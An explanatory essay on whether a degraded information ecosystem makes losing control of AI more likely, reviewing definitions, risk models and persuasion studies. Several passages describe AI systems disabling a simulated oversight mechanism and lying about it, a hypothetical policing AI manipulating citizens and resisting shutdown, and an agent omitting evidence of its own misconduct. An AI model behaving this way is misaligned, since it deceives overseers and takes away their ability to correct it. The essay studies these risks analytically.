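# How a Degraded Information Ecosystem Could Make Losing Control of AI More Likely

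## What loss of control and a degraded information ecosystem mean

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means that AI systems operate outside human control and that regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. An information ecosystem is the set of people, institutions and technologies through which a society produces, checks, spreads and uses information. Some researchers think a degraded information ecosystem makes loss of control more likely, because a society that is bad at finding out what is true will also be bad at noticing dangerous AI systems and acting on what it notices. Each term has several meanings, and an argument that holds for one meaning can fail for another.

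### Two forms of losing control

The definition above follows the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research review by an international group of experts, which reserves "loss of control" for cases where recovery is "extremely costly or impossible". Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes between these two cases. People need a plan for containing the system if recovery is extremely costly but still possible, while only measures taken beforehand can help if it is impossible.

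Other definitions are looser. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) defines loss of control as a system leaving its authorised limits when its human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the result. It also describes a US Senate bill whose definition includes any system that behaves contrary to human instruction. Read literally, that includes a chatbot that ignores a request for a short answer. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) applies the term to two security incidents from July 2026. A true warning about "loss of control" in the broad sense can therefore describe something fairly routine rather than the catastrophe meant by the narrow sense, which has not happened.

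In the adversarial form of loss of control, an AI system works against its overseers. It might hide what it is doing, give false answers about it, or copy itself to computers its developer does not run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for this: the system has the capabilities to undermine control, it has a propensity to use them to do so, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity. Researchers have produced some of this behavior in laboratories. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done.

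A system is misaligned if its goals conflict with its developers' intentions, but a misaligned system is not necessarily out of control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that developers might keep such a system in check with good enough safeguards. Control then depends on somebody finding out in time what the system is doing.

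In the gradual form, which involves no adversary, people hand over decisions to AI systems, each handover sensible by itself, until they cannot take the decisions back because nobody can follow them any longer or nobody still has the skills to make them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the two forms "active" and "passive" loss of control. Gruetzemacher uses "adversarial" and "accidental", and includes fast accidents in the second class, such as AI systems interacting at speeds that no human can supervise. Responders must be ready to escalate against an adversary because it adapts to countermeasures, whereas an accident stops once something breaks the chain of interactions behind it, much as a trading halt interrupts a market crash.

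Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies on eight properties that matter for the adversarial form of loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Their overall verdict was "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the outcome. No study gave strong grounds for expecting its results to carry over to real deployments. The systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier, and Uuk and colleagues did not assess the gradual form. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities from July, reports growing evidence of control-undermining capabilities but judges them insufficient for an actual loss of control.

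Those judgements concern systems that are changing quickly. AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates them, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports that at the start of 2026 the best model succeeded about half the time at software tasks of roughly five hours. Its successor managed tasks of about twelve hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. By November, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the figure was about a working week and was doubling every 3.6 months. These numbers are only roughly comparable because METR had added longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, note in their title that the capabilities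 are also "getting harder to measure". Models' judgement lags behind these gains. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that inside OpenAI, a leading AI company, agents now finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models. Agents of this kind already do a good part of the work in the places where people would have to notice a problem first.

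### What being in control involves

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the literature discusses losing control without explaining what control is. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, because it will happen anyway. Someone in control must be able to set and revise goals. They need enough capacity to cope with whatever disrupts the plan, and the parts of their organisation must not work against each other. They also need a working control loop, which depends on information.

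A control loop repeats three steps: sensing what is happening, deciding what to do, and intervening. Chin and colleagues use the response to ozone depletion as an example of a loop that worked for humanity as a whole. Scientists detected the thinning of the ozone layer, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, the bans took effect, and the layer began to recover. If any one step had failed, the others would have achieved little.

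*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) distinguishes four ways control can fail. A controller may take an unsafe action because the feedback is corrupted, delayed or incorrect. A controller may also act unsafely despite correct feedback. In the other two cases, the controller chooses the right action, but either something blocks it on the way or the process fails to respond. Better information helps with bad feedback, and it may help a controller who misreads good feedback. It does not help when an emergency switch has become disconnected from the machine, so bad information can explain only some losses of control.

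Chin and colleagues' account is too broad to define the catastrophe, since it implies that a person who misses a train has lost some control. It is more useful as a description of the parts of control. It also shows that control always belongs to someone, at some level. A company can have complete control of its AI model while voters have no influence over the company. That may be a serious political problem, but the model is still under human control.

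### Who exercises control, and what they would need to know

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, hold most of the direct means of controlling AI. Fortune (2026) reported in September that, according to OpenAI, people at the company still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems. Others can act only through those people or by constraining them.

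| Who | What they can do | What they would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's technical staff | Watch systems at work, halt a training run, report a problem | What the systems do when no test is under way, and which activity escapes monitoring |
| A developer's executives and board | Pause, deploy or withhold a system; pay for safeguards | What staff and evaluators found, how sure they are, and what they could not examine |
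| Governments, including legislators, regulators and courts | Set rules, demand evidence, order a halt, impose penalties | What systems can do before release, what has already gone wrong, and whether anyone outside the company has checked |
| The public, including journalists and customers | Vote, campaign, expose, take their business elsewhere | Whether a danger is real, who could reduce it, and whose word on the matter deserves trust |

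The groups lower in the table know less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that developers' information about their products remains largely proprietary, and commercial considerations make it hard for them to share their risk assessments. The expert working group behind the study by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suspected that policymakers lacked even a general awareness of loss of control. Their institute ran two tabletop exercises, in which people played decision-makers in simulated crises, and became convinced that this gap was real, though two exercises are weak evidence of how large it is.

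Outside oversight means the checks on AI developers by people who do not work for them: legislators, regulators, courts, journalists, independent evaluators and voters. A developer's engineers can look at a system's logs, but outside overseers mostly work from claims relayed through several intermediaries, so they depend far more on the information ecosystem.

### Five ways an information ecosystem can be degraded

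A degraded information ecosystem is one in which true and important claims are less likely to be found, disclosed, believed or used than they were or could be. An ecosystem that has never declined can still be degraded if it is worse than it could be. For example, public knowledge of what happens inside AI companies may never have been good.

Epistemic harm is damage to the ability of people or institutions to form accurate beliefs and reason well. The notion comes from *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026), which traces the harm to three mechanisms: persuasion and manipulation by AI, cognitive offloading (handing mental work to a tool), and feedback loops that narrow the range of ideas in circulation. A false story does epistemic harm if a regulator acts on it, but not if nobody believes it.

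People who discuss degraded information ecosystems tend to treat at least five kinds of degradation as one, but cases from inside and outside AI show that each can occur without the others.

False claims are the most familiar form of degraded information, and they can arise without anyone lying. On Air France Flight 447, ice crystals temporarily blocked the airspeed sensors. Chin and colleagues recount how the unreliable readings began a chain of events that ended in complete loss of control of the aircraft. The problem was incorrect data, rather than secrecy or a crew that didn't care about its speed.

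People who distrust true claims can make bad decisions even when they have the correct information. Before the space shuttle Challenger launched in 1986, engineers correctly warned that its seals could fail in the cold. NASA's managers, under schedule pressure, went ahead with the launch, and everyone on board died. Distrust may not fully explain their decision, since managers can believe a warning and still accept the risk, but fact-checking could not have improved the warning because it was already correct.

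Secrecy can degrade an information ecosystem even when everything published is true. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators had extensive access to Anthropic, a frontier developer, to judge how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, but readers still cannot check the reasoning.

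When attention is scarce, people miss information that is available to anyone who looks. In May 2026, on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, Starbucks Korea promoted a tumbler called a "tank" with a slogan that an AI tool had allegedly helped to write. Many Koreans took the slogan as mockery of the democracy movement. Chin and colleagues note that seven people had reportedly taken part in a four-stage approval, and that some signed off without opening the attachments. Careful reviewers could have noticed the date and the product's name, but not the slogan, which someone added later without sending it up for approval.

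Loss of the skill to judge facts is harder to notice, because the facts themselves remain available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower some months after they began working with AI assistance. This is a single study that found a small effect on a task very different from overseeing AI, but it is relevant because it measures how well people perform once the tool is gone.

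The distinctions between these problems matter because a remedy for one can fail to help with another, or make it worse. Fact-checking does not reveal redacted information. Forcing companies to publish more adds to the material that nobody reads. Teaching people to be suspicious protects them against fakes but may also lead them to dismiss a true warning. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an extreme version of this last effect, "epistemic learned helplessness", in which people stop trying to tell truth from falsehood because it has become too hard.

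### Risk factors and direct causes

A risk factor makes a catastrophe more likely but is neither the catastrophe nor its direct cause. In the Challenger disaster, the direct cause was a failed seal, and schedule pressure was a risk factor. Schedule pressure doesn't destroy a spacecraft by itself, and many launches made under pressure succeed.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* applies this kind of reasoning to AI. A war between two smaller states does not make an AI system escape anyone's control. The hypothesis is that war makes people more willing to deploy systems they cannot properly control and to give them dangerous powers, at a time when detecting trouble and containing it are unusually hard. Those who see bad information as a risk factor make a claim of the same shape. For the adversarial form it can be put as a product:

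P(loss of control) = P(a dangerous system gets its opportunity) × P(nobody stops it in time, given that it has the opportunity)

As an invented example, suppose there is a 4% chance that a dangerous system gets an opportunity to escape human control, and overseers would miss half of such cases. The chance of losing control is then 2%. If bad information leads overseers to miss three quarters of cases, it rises to 3%, although the system is no more dangerous than before. Bad information might also raise the 4% by leading people to deploy a system they would otherwise have held back. It makes no difference if no dangerous system ever arises, or if nobody could stop one even with perfect knowledge. When control is lost gradually, there is no single moment of opportunity, so we have to ask of each decision people hand over whether they would have kept it if they had understood what they were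 giving up.

Calling a degraded information ecosystem a risk factor for loss of control is a causal claim, and a correlation would not establish it. For example, fierce competition between companies could cause both secrecy and hasty deployment. If the hasty deployment then led to loss of control, secrecy would be correlated with that loss without contributing to it, and ending the secrecy would not reduce the danger. Supporting the causal claim requires showing that repairing the information ecosystem, with everything else unchanged, would make losing control less likely.

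## The argument that bad information raises the risk

The argument turns on outside correction, meaning cases where a developer changes course because someone who does not work for it found a problem or forced a change. It has three premises:

1. AI and other forces are degrading the information ecosystem.
2. This degradation weakens outside correction of AI developers, through poorer oversight, missed warnings and manipulated policy.
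3. Outside correction makes AI more likely to stay under human control.

If all three are true, the degradation raises the chance of losing control.

Premise 2 covers several failures. A regulator may ask a developer the wrong questions because it does not know what the developer knows. People may dismiss a true report of a dangerous incident. Legislators may weaken a bill because they mistook a paid campaign for the views of their voters.

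Premises 2 and 3 state the causal claim, and premise 1 adds that the cause is present now. Someone who thinks the public is about as well informed as it ever was will reject premise 1, but can still believe that better information would make AI safer.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated condition that bad information weakens the same correction that keeps AI under control. Disinformation might, for example, make voters worse at judging candidates' AI policies, while control depends mainly on whether a few independent evaluators can examine unreleased models. Premise 2 would then be true of voters and premise 3 true of evaluators, but the conclusion could still be false. It would also fail if outsiders mostly made things worse, for instance by forcing developers to spend their safety budget on useless paperwork. Premise 3 therefore has to specify whether outsiders raise or lower the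 risk, and it needs its own evidence.

### How the argument developed

In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) considered what would happen if software for changing people's minds improved faster than people's defences against it. The examples ranged from news feeds to a "coach" that tells a human persuader what to say next. Kokotajlo expected slow progress and a deterioration in collective reasoning, though "not a massive one". Kokotajlo argued that even a small deterioration mattered, because a society that gets worse at noticing and solving problems in general will also get worse at noticing and solving problems with AI.

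Kokotajlo concluded from this that the date to worry about is the point at which it becomes too late to prevent an AI takeover, which may come well before the takeover itself. If people need longer to recognise the danger and agree on a response, that point comes sooner, even if the technology advances no faster. Kokotajlo also thought the deterioration could be limited to AI safety researchers, or to the people they were trying to influence, and still be almost as bad. This makes the argument harder to dismiss than one about voters alone, since some of those people work for AI developers. Still, Kokotajlo gave only a 5% chance that the problem would be more important than AI alignment, the task of giving AI systems the goals their designers intend.

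A year later, Barnes (2021) took a more sceptical view in *Risks from AI persuasion*. Barnes agreed that persuasive AI could leave societies worse at making decisions, but guessed that the threat was perhaps a tenth the size of that from the standard scenarios of misaligned AI. One reason was that if AI capable of long-range strategic planning arrives before highly persuasive AI, its misalignment becomes the main danger, and the effect of persuasive software on public debate matters much less. Barnes gave a 15% chance that highly competent persuasion would become technically possible at least a year before such planning, and a 30% chance that an AI companion about as influential as a charismatic partner would, but called these "very made-up numbers".

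Barnes also had the impression that most past alarms about epistemic decline had been wrong, so a new one should meet a higher standard of evidence. That is fair for premise 1, at least where it concerns false beliefs spread by persuasion. It is less compelling for secrecy, because when a developer redacts an evaluator's findings, outsiders have a harder time correcting mistakes even if nobody has been persuaded of anything.

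In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) took the idea of a risk factor from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose definition includes anything that reduces people's ability to respond to a catastrophe. They drew a diagram with arrows from present-day AI to the main sources of existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's long-term future. In the diagram, AI's effects on social media lead to worse political decisions, and also directly to greater danger from pandemics and environmental damage.

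In Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's scheme, no arrow runs directly from social media to unaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that has at least human-level ability across most tasks and whose goals conflict with people's. The arrow to that danger comes from arms races, in which rivals cut corners on safety. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen thought information mattered most where the public's actions directly change how bad an outcome is. In a pandemic, for example, millions of people decide whether to wear a mask. AI has no obvious equivalent, because ordinary people do not operate the safeguards. The scheme still allows an indirect route, in which misinformed and polarised voters elect representatives who refuse to compromise, and laws against serious dangers then fail to pass. Premise 2 depends on indirect routes like this, which is one reason to expect bad public information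 to have a weaker effect for AI than for pandemics.

Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) made other parts of the argument in separate sections of *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, presented at the same conference. In the section on public reasoning, they warned that people might stop trusting sources once trusted across party lines, which would make collective action harder. Their example was hesitancy about Covid-19 vaccines and masks. In the section on science, they described a "pacing problem", where regulation falls behind technology. Developers know more about their products than regulators do, pay higher salaries and lobby to keep arrangements that suit them. These problems predate advanced AI, and only the difference in knowledge is a problem of information, so lobbying might still defeat a regulator who knew everything the developer knew.

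Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside's *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) listed persuasive AI among malicious uses, alongside bioterrorism. That drew attention to people who set out to mislead, whereas much of the degradation in the earlier accounts could happen without anyone intending it.

By 2025 several writers were more interested in how harms combine. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) examined a "polycrisis", in which AI causes several harms that make one another worse, and described four ways these harms could reduce a society's ability to respond. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest. Repeated emergencies could exhaust institutions, as Covid-19 exhausted British hospitals. Rich people might be sheltered from the damage and so have little reason to stop it. Finally, disinformation and very rapid change could leave people ignorant, distrustful and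 unable to agree on what was happening.

Bales connected this directly to loss of control. Bales thought a crisis would weaken the common argument that people could resist an AI takeover with the help of their own AI tools, because a society already in crisis would be less likely to recognise the danger, agree that it had to act and coordinate a response. It might also have handed so much power to AI systems that even a moderately capable one could succeed.

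This is the most explicit version of the argument, but Bales deliberately followed the paths on which things go badly, and aimed only to show that the outcome was plausible enough to deserve study. Dramatic accidents might instead reduce the risk by leading to careful regulation, and living through a polycrisis might reduce it by making people more wary of AI. Bales doubted that extra wariness would leave people better off overall, because they would have little capacity left to act on it, but did not try to measure either effect. Bad information is also only one of Bales's four mechanisms, so repairing it would leave the other three in place.

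Bales described a related model by Kasirzadeh, whose 2025 paper distinguishes "decisive" existential risks, which arrive in a single event, from "accumulative" ones, which build up from smaller harms. Kasirzadeh relied on systems analysis and an openly speculative picture of the world in 2040, while Bales looked for more concrete mechanisms. On either account, bad information can matter even if no single false story is disastrous.

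*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) adds a feedback loop. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI can spend some of the profit on influencing policy and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier and brings in more profit. Meanwhile, the people who might object lose income and bargaining power. This process can therefore weaken people's ability to correct it, even if no AI system tries to deceive anyone.

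In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) listed dangers such as AI with extraordinary persuasive powers and ideologies that spread like viruses, but judged that AI's overall effect on public reasoning would probably be good. *beware epistemic collapse*, a blog post, accepts the dangers but disputes the judgement, arguing that a good result would take much more work than people assume. This disagreement matters because the harms establish premise 1 only if they outweigh the ways AI helps people find things out. Clarke and Whittlestone, for instance, pointed to machine learning that predicted how the Zika virus and SARS-CoV-2 would spread.

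Yang and colleagues take a middle position. They think AI could improve human reasoning more than any earlier technology but will not do so by default. They also think its harmful effects are likely to amplify one another, and suggest that people's ability to deal with AI risks may depend on how well their institutions withstand epistemic harm. In this version of the argument, the average citizen's beliefs matter less than whether regulators, courts and newspapers can still establish facts.

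### Risk factor, tool, or part of the loss

Barnes was unsure whether to treat persuasion as a separate threat, an example of the difficulty of alignment, or a background change in the world. Other writers have divided the subject differently, and three distinct claims have emerged.

Bad information may be a risk factor, as in the three premises above. In that case, the information ecosystem degrades first, for whatever reason, and people then fail to correct a danger from AI. The AI system that escapes control may not have contributed to the degradation. For example, a fabricated scandal could distract a society from a real flaw in a model that never produced false information.

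An AI system may also use bad information as a tool. In this case the misaligned system comes first and creates the false beliefs. Clarke and Whittlestone give the example of AI systems that take over law enforcement after developers train them to minimise reported crime. At first reported crime falls and law enforcement seems to improve, so the authorities come to depend on the systems and invest less in training people to do the work. But reported crime can differ from actual crime, and as the systems grow more capable, they keep the reported figure low by hiding failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens. Eventually they may resist being shut down, because human intervention would make reported crime rise again.

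Improving public debate in general would do little about this unless it gave people a measure of crime that the systems could not influence. Barnes guessed that a quarter of scenarios resembling alignment failure would involve society-wide persuasion, while almost all would involve some deception. If that is roughly right, the more common problem is an AI system that misleads the few people responsible for it.

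Bad information may also be part of the loss of control itself. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions work in people's interest partly because people make deliberate choices, such as voting or boycotting a company, and partly because institutions need human labour. If AI replaces that labour, people could lose influence while the economy keeps growing, and the growth could hide the change from anyone who relies on the usual statistics. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) applies the idea of gradual disempowerment to information, arguing that people may lose power as they rely on AI agents to process what they know about the world. If they cannot check what the agents tell them, they no longer do their own sensing, which is the first step in any control loop.

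On this view, the degradation is already a partial loss of control. It does not have to cause one through a regulator, so premises 2 and 3 are unnecessary. *The AI Risk Spectrum* similarly lists "epistemic erosion" as a systemic risk in its own right, separate from "risk amplifiers" such as races between developers, which make other risks worse.

However, this stretches the meaning of loss of control. If losing control means that regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible, people who understand the world only through AI agents but could switch to other sources within a month have not lost it. Better information also would not always prevent gradual loss of control. A company may understand exactly what it gives up by letting AI make its decisions, and do it anyway because its competitors have.

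All three claims can apply to the same event. Suppose a legislature relies on AI agents to summarise everything it reads, and one agent leaves out evidence of its own misconduct. Legislators then cancel an inquiry that would also have uncovered a dangerous flaw in another company's model. Their dependence on the agent is part of a gradual loss of control, the agent uses bad information as a tool, and the missing evidence is a risk factor for losing control of the other company's model. Adding separate estimates of the three risks would count this event three times.

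### A worked example

The risk-factor claim is the easiest of the three to put into numbers. Suppose a developer's safeguards have a serious flaw. Outsiders can correct it only if they detect it, if the people with power to intervene believe them, and if those people then act:

P(correction) = P(detected) × P(believed, given detection) × P(acted on, given belief)

All the numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose the three chances are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Outsiders then correct the flaw 36% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36) and fail to correct it 64% of the time. If an uncorrected flaw ends in loss of control 10% of the time, and a corrected one never does, the risk is 6.4%.

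Now suppose the information ecosystem degrades. Outsiders still detect the flaw 90% of the time, but the chance that they are believed falls to 50%, and the chance that someone then acts falls to 40%. The flaw is corrected only 18% of the time, and the risk rises to 8.2%. These figures assume that a flaw exists. If there were only a 50% chance of one, both risks would be half as large.

Correction has become half as likely, yet the risk has risen by only 1.8 percentage points, or about 28% of its earlier level. The rise is modest because most flaws went uncorrected even before the degradation. How much harm it does to halve the chance of correction depends heavily on the starting point:

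| Chance of correction before | Chance after halving | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | 1.0% | 5.5% |
| 36% | 18% | 6.4% | 8.2% |
| 4% | 2% | 9.6% | 9.8% |

So the argument should most worry people who think outside oversight now works well. Someone who thinks regulators are already nearly powerless has little reason to fear further degradation, since there is little correction left to lose, but may still have good reason to want improvement. Raising the chance of correction from 4% to 50% would cut the risk from 9.6% to 5%, if better information could achieve such a large change without new legal powers.

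Small losses at several steps can have a large combined effect. If bad information reduces each of the three chances by a fifth, the overall chance of correction falls by almost half, because 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is about 0.51. A general decline in trust could plausibly reduce all three, because evaluators would get fewer tips from employees, officials would doubt the evaluators' reports, and politicians would struggle to win support for action.

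The steps may also be correlated, with people more likely to act on the kinds of flaws they more readily believe in. Suppose half of all flaws are blatant and half are subtle, and outsiders detect 90% of each. People have a 100% chance of believing in a blatant flaw and an 80% chance of acting on it, compared with 60% and 20% for a subtle one. The averages are still 80% and 50%, as in the original example, but the overall chance of correction rises from 36% to 41%, and the risk falls from 6.4% to 5.9%.

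This seemingly encouraging result comes entirely from the blatant flaws. Outsiders correct only 11% of the subtle ones. If subtle flaws are also more dangerous, perhaps because an AI system is concealing them, the true risk could be considerably higher than the average suggests.

Most developers also have more than one possible source of correction. Suppose their own engineers independently catch 70% of flaws, whatever the public believes. Halving outside correction then raises the risk from 1.9% to 2.5%, which is a 28% increase but only about half a percentage point. People who think control depends on what happens inside the laboratories can accept the whole argument and still consider the effect small.

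The effect can be larger when there are several outside routes to correcting a flaw. Suppose a regulator, a court and a newspaper each have an independent 36% chance of getting it corrected. All three fail 26% of the time, so the risk is 2.6%. If bad information cuts each chance to 18%, all three fail 55% of the time and the risk more than doubles, to 5.5%. But the chances may not be independent. If all three rely on the same evaluator's report, and always succeed or fail together, the risks return to 6.4% and 8.2%.

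## Whether AI is making public beliefs worse

Premise 1 is that AI and other forces are degrading the information ecosystem. Most of the evidence about public beliefs comes from experiments in which people report their opinions before and after talking to a chatbot. These experiments leave little doubt that AI can change minds. It is harder to tell whether AI does so on a large scale in ordinary life, and whether the people it persuades end up with less accurate beliefs than they would otherwise have had.

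### How far chatbots move opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 76,977 UK adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The model argued for a stance the researchers had picked in advance. Participants rated their agreement with that stance from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

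Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points. Telling them to supply facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction. Giving the models information about the participant added less than half a point, which counts against the common fear of messages tailored to each person's weaknesses. A month after talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o, participants still showed about 40% of the original shift.

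How developers trained a model affected its persuasiveness more than its size did. Ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also built a second model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would persuade the participant most. With its help, a small, freely available model became at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, so persuasive AI is unlikely to stay limited to a few large companies.

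Conversation with an AI model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages in two US studies, so the gain may depend on the model and the setting. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found in three experiments with 4,829 people that AI-written messages shifted attitudes without any conversation, even on divisive subjects such as an assault weapons ban.

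People can change their opinion about taxes without coming to believe anything false, so premise 1 depends on how the models changed people's opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims from the 2025 conversations and rated 81% of them accurate, but the most persuasive set-ups were less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive features would move opinions by about 16 points, and by 26 among people who had disagreed at the start. Nearly 30% of the claims in such conversations were inaccurate.

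The falsehoods were probably a by-product, because a model told to invent information became less accurate but no more persuasive. David Rand, a co-author, suspects that a chatbot pressed for more and more facts runs out of true ones (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). If so, models that can recall more facts should make fewer false claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a chatbot that made almost three times as many claims per message as the 2025 average, and 95.7% of them were accurate. This is only one model, but the result suggests that developers can reduce the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy.

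### Voters and expert persuaders

To test whether chatbots could change voters' views of candidates, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters towards Trump by 1.5 points according to Waldron, or 2.3 points according to Czarnek in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. About a third of the effect lasted a month.

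Rand told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect", though larger than that of campaign advertisements. It also rarely changed how people planned to vote, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Many participants warmed slightly to a candidate they still opposed.

The same design produced shifts of about 10 points among opposition voters in Canada and Poland, and of at least 10 points on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. The effect on views of Trump was probably smaller because Americans had firmer opinions about him than about psychedelics. Most people have thought even less about how to regulate AI, so the larger figures may be a better guide to campaigns about AI regulation. In Poland, the effect fell by 78% when the researchers stopped the chatbot from citing facts. In all three countries, chatbots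 that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, despite instructions to stay factual.

The next experiments compared AI with skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) arranged 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was human. Some of the human persuaders had qualified through a four-round tournament. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

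| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

None of the human persuaders in the first two experiments reliably beat the AI average. Coaching did not close the gap, even though debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place. The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write short messages at a human pace. It normally wrote 294 words in under a second and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Under the limits, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters.

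In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for that charity raised it by 7 pence.

These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, usually about ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after four and a half months.

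### A public that can look away

Participants in these studies had signed up for paid surveys, and in the 2026 experiments they typically spent 14 minutes on a political conversation. Most people would not do that for a stranger's campaign. A campaign still has to get people's full attention, however much an AI system could achieve with it.

A rough calculation with invented audience sizes shows how much reach matters. Suppose a campaign persuades 2% of voters to have such a conversation, and each of them shifts by 12.9 points. Average opinion among all voters moves by about 0.26 points, of which 0.04 points remain ten months later. An advertisement that moves its viewers by half a point but reaches 60% of voters moves the average by 0.3 points, slightly more than the conversations do at first, because far more people see it.

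This calculation could understate the danger in the long run. Hundreds of millions of people already go to chatbots for answers every week, sometimes about politics, so nobody has to lure them into the conversation. A slight slant in a popular chatbot's ordinary replies could therefore reach far more people than any campaign. It might also have a much smaller effect on each person than a model instructed to persuade, and experiments of the kind described so far cannot measure that effect. They also did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate or whether each conversation only produces the same temporary shift.

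Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that the people in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that disclosing this intention reduces persuasion, so a covert chatbot might be more persuasive than one in an open experiment. Labeling a text only as AI-written does not seem to reduce persuasion, according to research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite in the 2026 study.

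### What happened in real elections

Nearly half the world's population could vote in 2023 and 2024, and some commentators predicted that AI would cause an electoral disaster. Simon and Altay (2025) conclude in *Don't Panic Yet* that this did not happen, and that politicians' willingness to lie mattered far more. They cite a report by the Democratic-aligned group Higher Ground Labs, which found that most US campaign teams used AI only for low-stakes work such as drafting emails and managing events. They also cite a study of 91,452 posts that users of the social network X had marked as misleading. The AI-generated posts were more likely than the others to be entertainment, and were more positive in tone.

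This evidence makes it very unlikely that AI had a catastrophic effect in 2024, but a small effect remains plausible. If AI had shifted a national vote by half a percentage point, researchers would have struggled to separate that from everything else that moved voters. Most campaigns had also barely begun to use AI.

Political advertisers were using AI much more by the US midterm elections of November 2026. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) lists at least 164 political advertisements made or enhanced with AI by early September, up from 33 in May. Campaigns and other groups had spent just under $80 million on them, and the project's researchers think their count is too low. Most of the advertisements and most of the money supported Republicans. The researchers found some of the advertisements by searching for AI disclaimers, so they were probably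 more likely to miss advertisements without one.

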